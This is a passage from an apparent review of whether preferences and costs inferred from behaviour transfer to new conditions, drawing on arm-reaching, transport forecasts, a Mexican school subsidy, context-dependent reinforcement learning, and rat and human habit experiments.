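Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures. For 15 of the 20 people, the best mixture consisted mostly of two costs, mechanical energy and joint acceleration. Averaged over everyone, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness, which includes acceleration, about 35%. Energy alone predicted paths that curved too much, while acceleration alone predicted paths that curved the wrong way from two of the postures. A mixture with fixed weights got the curvature right but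 missed the landing point by about 8 cm, compared with 5 cm for acceleration alone.

Berret and colleagues fitted and evaluated the costs on the same five postures, so their main result does not test prediction in a new condition. They also made two smaller checks in other conditions. In one, two people reached for a horizontal bar, which removes the effect of gravity, and the mixture again did better than the costs based on torque. In the other, the mixture accurately predicted ordinary reaches to a point, but many costs make similar predictions for that task.

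They also suggest that the weights may vary with the starting posture, and warn that a theory allowing any combination of costs for any task could be unfalsifiable. The warning applies to later work on reaching in three dimensions. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr, 2018) and *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control* (Oguz, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) both report that the balance between costs on the path and costs on the forces depends on the arm's posture at the start and end. As with hunger and food, a shift in this balance helps predict new reaches only if the modeler specifies it in advance.

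The same recordings can also support different costs. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the reaches of 15 people from the bar experiment and let the weights change during the movement. They found joint acceleration dominated, with a smaller role for changes in torque and little for energy. They doubt that the data can identify the energy cost.

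Their method assigns seven weights to every two time steps, so a movement of 100 steps has 200 joint angles and 350 weights. When they fit each person and posture separately, the cost can therefore come close to just describing the path. Their more interesting result comes from a single set of weights fit to all 75 movements, across every person and posture. They report that it reduced the average error in joint angles from 15.4 to 11.2 degrees, about 27%, compared with the earlier fixed weights. But the overall row for this model is identical to a row from the fits to single people and postures, apparently because of a copying error. Averaging the results for the five postures gives 12.5 degrees against 15.7, a reduction of 20%.

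The fitting data included all five postures, so this doesn't test prediction in a new condition either. Mehrdad and colleagues name reaching in three dimensions as the next test.

An earlier preprint by the same group, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025), came a little closer. They fitted the weights to ten of one person's reaches from each posture, then predicted that person's other ten reaches and those of a second person, with errors of about 8 degrees in both cases. The first person's other ten reaches test prediction on held-out data. The second person has a different arm, which in principle is a change of dynamics, but one extra person with a similar build would reveal little about transfer.

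### Balancing a cursor

Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, tried to identify what people and monkeys were aiming for. Their subjects moved a hand from side to side to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds. The cursor moved according to

$$\dot x = \lambda (x + p)$$

where $x$ is the cursor's position, $p$ the hand's position, and $\lambda$ sets the difficulty. If the cursor is to the right of the center, the hand has to move left to stop it, and it has less time to do so when $\lambda$ is large.

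A subject can succeed by keeping the cursor near the center or by keeping it still wherever it is. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated both aims, using a cost with a large weight on position for the first and a cost with a large weight on velocity for the second. The simulated cursor moved quickly but not far under the position cost, and drifted slowly under the velocity cost. The researchers then trained a classifier on the simulations to tell the two aims apart.

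To test the classifier, Sadeghi and colleagues told six people to keep the cursor at the center and another six to keep it still. The classifier, trained without human data, identified each person's aim correctly. Berniker and colleagues had no such check, since nobody can instruct a person to have a particular sense of effort. The classifier also labeled two monkeys and six people who had received no instructions. One monkey mostly controlled position and the other velocity. But many trials fell between the two types, and Sadeghi and colleagues think subjects may mix the aims or switch between them. If so, a cost inferred from one trial might not predict movement in the next, even if the task stays the same.

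Changing $\lambda$ changes the dynamics, and the simulations covered a wide range of difficulty. They reproduced the general trends in people and monkeys, such as faster hand responses at higher difficulty. The difference between the two instructed groups also held for both easy and moderately difficult trials. But the researchers did not infer a subject's aim at one difficulty and use it to predict that subject's behavior at another, though their data seem to allow it. They also simulated trials in which the cursor starts away from the center. These trials separated the two aims more clearly, but the researchers left the experiment for future studies.

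### Carrying loads and walking

Adding a load also changes the dynamics. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* compared seated reaching with and without a dumbbell in the hand, and notes that there is no consensus on which terms belong in the cost function. The comparison shows whether people move differently with a load, but testing an inferred cost would also require fitting it to the unloaded reaches and using it to predict the loaded ones.

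The review *Neuromuscular control* reports that simulations based on effort costs predict several features of how people walk and reach. These simulations assume that people minimize effort, rather than inferring a cost from one person's steps. Their success across different movements is some evidence that effort is a general cost, but it doesn't test whether the weights inferred for an individual carry over to a new task.

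The same review finds that effort costs often predict poorly how muscles share a load, and that they underestimate how much people tense opposing muscles at the same time. A cost can therefore predict a limb's path correctly while mispredicting the muscle activity that produces it.

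## Do preferences inferred from human choices predict choices under new conditions?

Economists have tested inferred preferences outside the laboratory because governments want to know how the public will respond to a new railway or subsidy before paying for it. These forecasts have to be based on choices people made under the old conditions.

### From choices to utilities

Economists call the reward *utility*. In a random utility model, a person's utility for option $i$ is

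$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $V_i$ depends on things the researcher measures, such as travel time and price, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else that affects the person's choice. Each person takes the option with the highest $U$. If the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

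$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

This is softmax choice with $\beta$ included in $V$. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, drawing on ideas from psychology, but he interpreted the randomness differently. McFadden (2002) explains in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that people have different tastes, so when a price rises, some switch and others stay, even though each person may be perfectly consistent.

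When a choice affects which choices a person will have later, economists use dynamic discrete choice models. In these models $V_i$ becomes an action value, which is the utility now plus the discounted value of the state the choice leads to. With Gumbel terms, the value of a state is the same logarithm of a sum that the soft-optimal planner uses, apart from a constant. Estimating such a model is therefore IRL with that planner, and it leaves the same ambiguity, one free number per state. Economists usually remove this ambiguity by fixing the utility of one option, often at zero.

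### Forecasting a railway

In the early 1970s, engineers in San Francisco were building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART. Planners mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with the zones' size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden thought these models were too coarse to predict the use of a new kind of transport. His team surveyed individual travelers in 1972 and 1973, estimated their preferences, and forecast how many would commute by BART. In 1975, after the trains had started running, the team interviewed the same people again.

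A simplified example shows how choices between cars and buses can predict the use of a train. Suppose the estimated utility is −0.05 per minute and −0.4 per dollar, so that a commuter will pay a dollar to save eight minutes. The car takes 40 minutes and costs $4, for a utility of −3.6. The bus takes 60 minutes and costs $1, for −3.4. The formula gives 55% bus and 45% car. A new train that takes 45 minutes and costs $2 has a utility of −3.05, and the predicted shares become 44% train, 31% bus and 25% car.

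A table of how often commuters took the car or the bus can't predict how many will take a new train, and neither can a reward assigned to the car or the bus by name. The forecast works only because the reward depends on travel time and cost, which the train has too. It also assumes that commuters have no special liking for trains, or that the modeler can measure that liking some other way.

| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual, 1975 | Error of the forecast (points) |
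|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips. BART's planners also expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). McFadden's forecast was much better. It came within a tenth of a percentage point for BART, but it missed the share driving alone by 4.1 points and overestimated the bus share by more than a fifth. Even with a perfect model, chance would typically shift a 6% share by about 0.8 points in a sample of 1,000, so the match for BART was partly luck.

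McFadden writes that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" because they overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and so underestimated the importance of reaching the station by car or bus. This error alone should have made the BART forecast inaccurate, so other errors presumably offset it.

The formula may also have contributed to the error for buses. In the example, the ratio of bus riders to drivers is the same before and after the train arrives, because it depends only on the utilities of those two options. A train that mostly attracts former bus riders would lower this ratio, and the model would then predict too many bus riders.

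ACCESS Magazine adds that few later forecasts for rail systems in other cities came close to actual ridership, although McFadden's models had been published by then. These errors count against his method only if the forecasters used it.

### Paying families to send children to school

In 1997, Mexico began a program called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income, and more than three quarters of the money was for schooling. To measure the effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the program and 186 to a control group.

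Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect without using any data from families who had received the money. They used data from the control villages and pre-payment data from the other villages. (The published article is Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*; the figures below are from the 2003 working paper.)

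In Todd and Wolpin's model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school or stays at home. Children can also work for pay from age 12. The couple values consumption, children, schooling and the time children spend at home. Each decision depends on all past births, so the planner has to cover about $3^{30}$ possible family histories (no birth, a girl or a boy in each of 30 years). Todd and Wolpin therefore solved the problem at 2,500 points and interpolated between them. They then adjusted the preferences until the observed choices were as probable as possible, which is the usual IRL loop.

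No family in these data had faced a price or a payment for attending school. What families did face was the wage a child gave up by attending. Let $y$ be the parents' income, $w$ the child's wage and $s$ the subsidy, and let $a$ be 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. The money available to the family is

$$y + s\,a + w(1-a) = (y+s) + (w-s)(1-a)$$

The right-hand side describes an unsubsidized family with $s$ more income and a child who could earn $s$ less. Wages and incomes already varied across families, so the data included evidence of how such a family would choose. So for a single decision, the subsidy was a less radical change than it looks. The forecast depends on the assumption that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's wage.

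For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidized villages, the forecast came within one percentage point of actual attendance, which was about three in four for both girls and boys. The errors were larger for narrower age groups.

| Children in subsidized villages, 1998 | Number | Actual attendance | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12–13 | 145 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Boys, 12–13 | 141 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
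| Girls, 14–15 | 78 | 57.3% | 51.3% |
| Boys, 14–15 | 121 | 61.2% | 65.6% |

The model's predictions for the older children are off by 6.0 and 4.4 points, in opposite directions. The groups are so small that each error is about one standard error, so chance could account for both. The model failed more clearly for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the trial's estimates for these groups are also imprecise.

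Predicting attendance is an easy test, however, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. Predicting the subsidy's effect on attendance is a stricter one. For girls aged 12 to 15, the trial measured an effect of 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted 10.1 points starting from the subsidized villages' earlier data, and slightly below 7.9 starting from the control villages. For boys, the model predicted about the same effect as for girls, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless households. In the full sample, which includes landowners, the measured effects for boys were close to those for girls, so the landless boys may have been an unusual group.

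Some of the agreement in attendance also comes from errors that cancel. The model's forecasts were a few points too low for unsubsidized children aged 12 to 15 but about right for subsidized children, so it must have overstated how strongly families respond to money.

### What the Mexican forecast rules out

The randomized trial makes the result easier to interpret than most tests in a changed environment. Todd and Wolpin (2023) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds* that random assignment makes the two groups of families alike, so a bad forecast must come from the model. They also argue for keeping the subsidized families' data from the modelers, who could otherwise try many versions of a model and keep whichever one fits. But withholding data makes estimates less precise, and *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* calls the practice intuitively appealing but "not well grounded". A simulated example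 that Todd and Wolpin discuss favors withholding half the sample and giving the modelers only one arm of the trial.

However, models that assume different preferences can make similar forecasts. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built another model of the same program that maximizes each child's utility separately and lets subsidy money count differently from wages. They included subsidized families in the data they used to estimate it. Todd and Wolpin's review reports that the two models made surprisingly similar predictions about untried policies, such as moving the payments from the early grades to the later ones. Leite, Narayan and Skoufias used a much simpler model in which families don't look ahead, and it also produced reliable forecasts for Mexico and for a similar program in Ecuador. These results support the claim that families weigh money against schooling, but they provide little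 evidence about whether families plan ahead.

Unlike the two forecasts above, those in a pension study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise were compared with a fitted policy's. A firm's pension plan gave workers a strong reason to stay until 55 and to leave before 65, and in 1982 the firm offered a one-time bonus to older workers who retired. The researchers estimated their models on earlier data and then forecast departures under the bonus. The model in which workers plan ahead forecast better than a purely statistical model of who leaves. But in a study of young men's careers by Keane and Wolpin, a planning model was better than a statistical one at forecasting white-collar employment and worse at forecasting blue-collar employment.

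### Options that people learned in separate pairs

Travel time and wages are measured in units that people can compare. In reinforcement learning experiments, participants instead learn the value of abstract symbols from experience, and the experimenter can control which symbols they see together.

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, had participants choose between two symbols at a time. Each symbol paid a small reward with a fixed probability, and participants saw what both symbols would have paid. In one experiment, 21 people learned the following pairs, with 40 trials for each:

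- A paid 60% of the time and B 10%.
- C paid 80% of the time and D 70%.

Then, without warning, participants had to choose between A and C. Although C paid out more often, they preferred A on the first such trial (p = 0.0035).

Klein and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn only how much better a symbol is than the one beside it. A is better than B by 0.5, while C is better than D by only 0.1. An ordinary learner would instead store the payoff rates of A and C, which are 0.6 and 0.8. Softmax choice depends only on differences in value, so the two learners choose with the same probabilities within the original pairs. With $\beta = 5$, both choose A over B 92% of the time and C over D 62%. When A is paired with C, the ordinary learner chooses A 27% of the time and the relative learner chooses it 88%.

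Each pair is a separate state, and IRL leaves one number undetermined in each state, so a modeler can't infer from choices within pairs whether A is worth more than C. The natural assumption that a symbol's value equals its payoff fails here.

The two other experiments, with 30 and 24 people, help rule out simpler explanations. When two symbols had each beaten their original partners by the same margin, participants chose the better-paying one no more often than chance. Confusion about the new pairing could explain that result, but it doesn't explain why, when two symbols paid equally often, participants preferred the one that had been paired with a much worse partner. The models' parameters were estimated from the learning phase, so predicting the first choice in a new pairing tested them in a changed environment. The relative model gave the symbol that a participant chose an average probability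 of 0.62 in one experiment and 0.63 in the other. The ordinary model's averages were 0.43 and 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Brain scans from the 24-person experiment also fit the relative model. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, rose when the chosen symbol paid and fell when the rejected one did. Klein and colleagues found no signal that could update a separate payoff rate for each symbol, though they note that this kind of brain imaging might miss a brief one.

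Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, varied the size of the stakes. Their 60 participants learned to choose between symbols in four pairs. They could win money in two pairs and lose it in the other two, with €1 at stake in one pair of each kind and 10 cents in the other. In every pair, the better symbol gave the good outcome 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Participants then chose between the symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback.

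The better symbol of the 10-cent winning pair earns 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of the €1 winning pair earns 25 cents. Across all combinations, participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol 41% of the time, and they also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when the two were compared directly. Similarly, they preferred a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average to one that gained 2.5 cents if the losing symbol had been the better one in its pair.

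Yet participants still did better than chance overall, so they hadn't forgotten the amounts. The best model gave each outcome a value that mixed its actual size with its standing in its own pair:

$$R = \omega R_{\text{relative}} + (1-\omega) R_{\text{actual}}$$

The relative part scores the better outcome in a pair as 1 and the worse as 0, whatever the stakes. Of the two winning symbols, the one that pays less has an average value of $0.75\omega + 0.075(1-\omega)$, and the other has an average value of 0.25. A person therefore prefers the symbol that pays less when $\omega$ exceeds about 0.26.

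In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, 75 participants chose the better option 73% of the time while learning and 65% of the time when tested on new combinations. But they chose correctly only 40% of the time when the test paired the best option from a losing context with the worst from a winning one. In *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026), accuracy on new combinations was likewise high when an option's rank in its original pair agreed with its payoff, and low when the two conflicted.

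### Can a value that adapts still transfer?

One response is to build the adaptation into the reward. The modeler adds the learning context to the state, as a model of an animal might include hunger, and specifies in advance how context changes value. If the same rule holds across tasks, the revised reward transfers and can predict choices that look irrational. Klein and colleagues' relative model predicted such choices when they were the first in each new pairing.

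But researchers have proposed several such rules, and models that fit the learning phase equally well can differ on new combinations. Klein and colleagues tried a variant that tracks each symbol's value relative to the average of its pair. It fitted the learning phase better than their own model in one experiment, but failed to predict the first choice between new pairings. In Bavard and colleagues' data, a model in which people value €1 less than ten times as much as 10 cents fitted the learning phase as well as the mixture did, but fitted the new combinations much worse.

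The form of the rule also matters when the number of options changes. Suppose one symbol pays 8 points in a set of 2 and 8, and another pays 8 points in a set of 2, 5 and 8. Under range normalization, people rescale a payoff by the lowest and highest in the set,

$$\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

so both symbols are worth 1 and people should be indifferent between them. Under divisive normalization, which in its simplest form divides each payoff by the total of the set, the first is worth 0.8 and the second 0.53. Range normalization, as *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* describes it, ignores the number of options. A reviewer's published summary of the paper reports that six experiments contradicted the divisive rule and supported a curved version of the range rule.

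A harder problem is that the strength of adaptation depends on the environment. Bavard and colleagues found that it grew as people learned, was greater when they also saw the outcome of the option they had rejected, and was related to how well they understood the structure of the task. Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2020), in *The construction and deconstruction of sub-optimal preferences through range-adapting reinforcement learning*, start from the idea that adaptation helps the brain encode outcomes efficiently and derive the counterintuitive prediction that it should become stronger when outcomes are less uncertain. So an $\omega$ estimated under one kind of training may be wrong under another. The rule transfers only if the modeler also knows how training affects $\omega$, which makes the rule as much a theory of learning as a reward.

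The adapted quantity may also not be a reward. Participants may want money but misremember what each symbol pays. In that case the reward is the same everywhere, and the modeler is wrong about the participants' beliefs. An experimenter could test this by telling participants the payoff rates just before the new choice. Those who want money and misremember should switch to the higher-paying symbol, while those who have come to like the symbol that paid more in its original pair should hesitate.

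*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes a third account, in which people give themselves an internal reward for achieving their goal in the task, on top of the money. This account predicted choices in the test about as well as range adaptation did. Habit could have a similar effect, because people choose the better symbol in a lopsided pair more often while learning. In their first two experiments, Klein and colleagues found no reliable sign that people favored symbols they had chosen more often. But *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) revives the idea that repetition biases such choices. If that is right, part of what looks like an adapted value is a policy fitted during learning that people carry over to new pairings.

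These distortions don't necessarily ruin forecasts like the one for BART. Klein and colleagues' participants saw each symbol only beside its partner. The bias was strongest on the first choice and, with feedback, faded over about ten trials, although a slight preference remained. McFadden's commuters could look up a fare or time a journey, and his team interviewed them after the trains were running. He suggests that people protect themselves from misperceptions with simple rules, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of judging them by eye, and that this is why forecasts based on self-interest are often roughly right. These forecasts might do worse for the first week of a new service, when people still judge it by the standards of the one they are used to.

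## When the environment changes, do animals pursue the goal or repeat the learned response?

Forecasts of commuting and schooling can fail because the researcher has misjudged what people want. Experiments with hungry rats largely avoid this problem because the experimenter controls when the rat eats and where the food is, and so knows the main reward before the test begins. If a planner given the right reward still mispredicts the rat's behavior after a change, the error comes from the planner or from the modeler's assumptions about what the rat knows.

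### Same place or same turn

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze. Clark Hull held that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, so that the sight of a junction comes to trigger a right turn. Edward Tolman thought a rat learns where things are and uses this knowledge to reach the food. In IRL terms, Hull's rat has only a policy, while Tolman's has a reward, a map and a planner.

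Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared the two views in 1946 with a plus-shaped maze, in an experiment described in Goodman's (2021) review, *Place vs. Response Learning*. Rats started some runs in the north arm and others in the south arm. For one group, the food was always in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the other group, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The first group learned much faster, and the researchers concluded that heading for a place is simpler for a rat than making a particular turn.

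Learning speed doesn't show what a trained rat will do after a change. To test that, Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats from the same starting arm, with the food always in the same place. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* explains that a rat trained this way can succeed by learning either the turn or the place. For the test, the experimenters moved the only landmark, a reflective disc, to the opposite side of the room. Most rats still made their usual turn.

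Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects, left them where they were, and changed the starting arm instead. Suppose a rat has learned to run from the north arm into the west arm, which is a right turn. If it starts in the south arm, a left turn takes it to the food's usual place and a right turn takes it to the east arm. The food reward predicts a left turn. The fitted policy predicts a right turn if the modeler describes the state as "at the center", but if the state includes the direction the rat came from, the policy's table has no entry for a rat coming from the south.

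Packard and McGaugh (1996) gave rats four runs a day for 14 days and tested them this way on days 8 and 16. A few minutes before each test, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anesthetic that briefly silences nerve cells, into one of two brain regions.

| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Most go to the food's place | Most repeat the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Most repeat the turn |
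| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Most go to the food's place | Most go to the food's place |

In rats injected with salt water, the food reward predicted choices after one week and the fitted policy predicted them after two. But silencing the caudate nucleus on day 16 sent the rats back to the food's location, so they still remembered where it was even though the caudate nucleus had taken control of the turn.

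According to Goodman, other factors besides the amount of training also influence what rats do. Rats head for the place more often in rooms with many landmarks, and repeat the turn more often in bare rooms or under stress, for example after smelling a predator. A second memory task during training can prevent the shift to repeating the turn. In water mazes, where rats swim to a hidden platform, some experimenters found the reverse order, with rats repeating the turn at first and heading for the place after more training. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that it was fruitless to ask whether rats are by nature place learners or turn learners.

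### Blocked paths and shortcuts

Tolman and Honzik (1930) changed the layout of a maze that had three paths to the food, one short, one medium and one long. The short and medium paths joined before the food and shared the last stretch. Rats learned to take the short path, and when a block closed it before the join, they backed out and took the medium one. For the test, the experimenters put the block in the shared stretch, where it closed both paths.

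Most rats took the long path when they met the block. A rat that had merely learned an order of preference would have backed out and tried the medium path, as it had done before. The food reward predicts the detour if the planner's map includes the new block. But a block removes an option, and under a soft-optimal planner every reward that fits the earlier runs predicts the same response to its removal. So the detour is evidence that the rats planned, and the experimenters' control over their hunger shows what they were planning for.

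Shortcuts are a harder test, because the rat has to choose a path it has never taken. In Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish's *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, the rats learned one route to the food and then faced a choice of new paths. A thesis by Williams reports that after four days of training, 36% took the most direct path. Tolman and colleagues thought more would have done so with longer training. Critics replied that the only light in the room was a small bulb behind the food box, so the rats may have run towards the light.

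Later results were also mixed. The introduction to *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) cites many cases of efficient detours and shortcuts, but also rats that needed several exposures to a set of paths before they used the best shortcut. People can make similar mistakes when judging the direction between two places in a walled maze.

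### Food that the rat no longer wants

Adams and Dickinson (1981) used a lever instead of a maze and changed the value of the food. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing the lever and received another kind free. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters made one kind unpleasant by following it with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, those whose earned pellets had become unpleasant pressed less than the others.

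The rat gets no pellets during such a test (psychologists call this testing "in extinction"), so it can't learn from the new results of pressing, just as the model may not be refit. To press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings the pellet and that the pellet is now bad.

Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the change pressed less for the spoiled food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call behavior that persists in this way a habit.

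Further training doesn't always have this effect:

- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol on a schedule that tied reward to the number of presses. After drinking alcohol beforehand they pressed less, even when they had trained for at least 100 sessions.
- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the cage. Rats were sensitive to the food's value after one session, but they quickly became insensitive.
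- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats showed no sensitivity after two or eight sessions and clear sensitivity after 16, but the effect was weaker again after extended training.

The schedule of rewards probably explains part of the difference. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* lists random-interval schedules and overtraining as the two main ways of producing habits in rodents. On a random-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable wait, so pressing faster earns little extra. A modeler therefore can't tell just from a rat's thousand lever presses whether it will stop when the food goes bad.

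### Five attempts to produce habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people behave like overtrained rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had trained for one day.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits in people by extending their training. In two of them, people pressed a pedal to avoid a mild shock or an unpleasant noise, then the experimenters removed the electrode or earpiece on one side. In another, people collected coins by pressing the correct key for each picture, then learned that some coins had lost their value. The last two closely followed the method of Tricomi and colleagues.

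The Bayes factor in the table measures how much more probable the results are if extra training made no difference to people's sensitivity to value than if it did. Values above 1 are evidence of no difference.

| What people worked for | People | Training: short / long | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 / 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4 / 48 / 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
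| Coins | 43 | 32 / 160 trials per picture | 4.04 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 / 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 / 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The evidence is weak for shocks and noises and moderate for the rest. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% on the side without the electrode and by 2% on the other side. In the snack experiments, the groups trained longer were no less sensitive than the others. In New York, the change in pressing differed between the two snacks by 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.84 after three. In Amsterdam, the differences were 1.41 and 1.39.

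Participants in every experiment by de Wit and colleagues made some responses for things that had lost their value, but extra training didn't increase the number. The researchers don't conclude from this that people lack habits. People may form habits and override them easily when nothing else demands their attention. Participants in the original study lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made planning harder. Three days of training may also be too short, since a diary study the researchers cite found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit (range 18 to 254).

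Later work gives some support to these explanations. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people with a phone game and found less sensitivity to value after longer training. The most engaged players received the most training and rewards but were more likely to remain goal-directed.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters can also mistake a goal for a habit. If someone still wants popcorn after eating a bowl of it, the reward predicts that they will press for more. De Wit and colleagues guarded against this mistake in the snack experiments by asking participants how much they wanted each snack. Another test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test failed to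 detect habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

### Storing where each state leads

A rat need not choose between planning from scratch and repeating a response. Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate method, the successor representation, in which the animal stores how often it can expect to visit each state in the future. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition

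$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(s_t = s')$ equals 1 if the animal is in state $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $M(s,s')$ counts expected visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less. The animal learns these numbers by following its usual policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of a state is then a simple sum:

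$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Because the animal stores rewards separately from its predictions, it can respond to a new reward without planning. But if the layout changes, its predictions are out of date until it has traveled the new routes.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) looked for this pattern in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of the same kind. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures. Sequence 1→3→5 ends in a \$10 reward, and sequence 2→4→6 ends in a \$1 reward. They then see only the later parts again, starting from pictures 3 and 4, with one change. In one condition, the rewards are swapped, so 5 pays \$1 and 6 pays \$10. In the other, the last pictures are swapped, so 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5, but 5 still pays \$10 and 6 still pays \$1. Finally,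 participants choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the change.

Picture 2 is now the better choice in both conditions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picture 1 was originally worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ and picture 2 was worth 0.81. The table shows the values three kinds of learner would calculate after the change.

| Learner | Rewards swapped: worth of 1 / 2 | Last pictures swapped: worth of 1 / 2 |
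|---|---|---|
| Plans from single steps | 0.81 / 8.1 | 0.81 / 8.1 |
| Successor representation | 0.81 / 8.1 | 8.1 / 0.81 |
| Stores only the worth of each picture | 8.1 / 0.81 | 8.1 / 0.81 |

The successor learner fails in the second condition because it still predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 5. It has new predictions for pictures 3 and 4, but it can't update its prediction for picture 1 without seeing that picture again or mentally replaying the sequence.

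In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people revised their choices more successfully after a change in rewards than after a change in the sequence. People still adapted somewhat to new sequences, which suggests that they combine stored predictions with planning.

A planner could produce the same difference if it learned new sequences more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, which corrects 90% of its error about a reward each time but only 30% of its error about a transition. In the example, it would switch to picture 2 after seeing the new rewards once, but would need to see the new sequences twice. Showing pictures 3 and 4 many times could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, because the slow planner would switch to picture 2 but a learner that relies on old predictions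 for picture 1 would not.

### Rats and people in the same changing maze

De Cothi and colleagues compared the three kinds of learner with nine rats and 18 people in a much larger environment. The rats looked for chocolate milk at a hidden spot on a floor of 10 by 10 squares. The people wore virtual reality headsets and looked for a hidden gold star that earned them money. Both groups first learned where the goal was with the whole floor in place. The experimenters then removed squares to create gaps, and changed the gaps every ten trials, for 25 layouts in all. The goal never moved. The ten trials on each layout started from different places and lasted at most 45 seconds each.

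The researchers moved each artificial learner along the path that a person or rat had taken, so that it gained the same experience. At each step, they applied a softmax choice rule to the learner's values to calculate the probability of the person's or rat's next step. The successor learner fitted best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The learner that stored only action values fitted worst.

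The successor learner had a consistent but small lead over the planner. Its log likelihood was higher by 538 for people and 225 for rats. Over 250 trials per individual, that is about 0.12 and 0.10 per trial, which makes an average trial 10 to 13% more probable under the successor learner than under the planner.

When the learners chose their own paths, the planner reached the goal more often than people did in the first five trials of a layout, and more often than rats throughout. So the planner overestimated the animals' success, even though it had the right goal and had to learn each layout from experience. People's paths were closer to the planner's in the first five trials and closer to the successor learner's in the last five.

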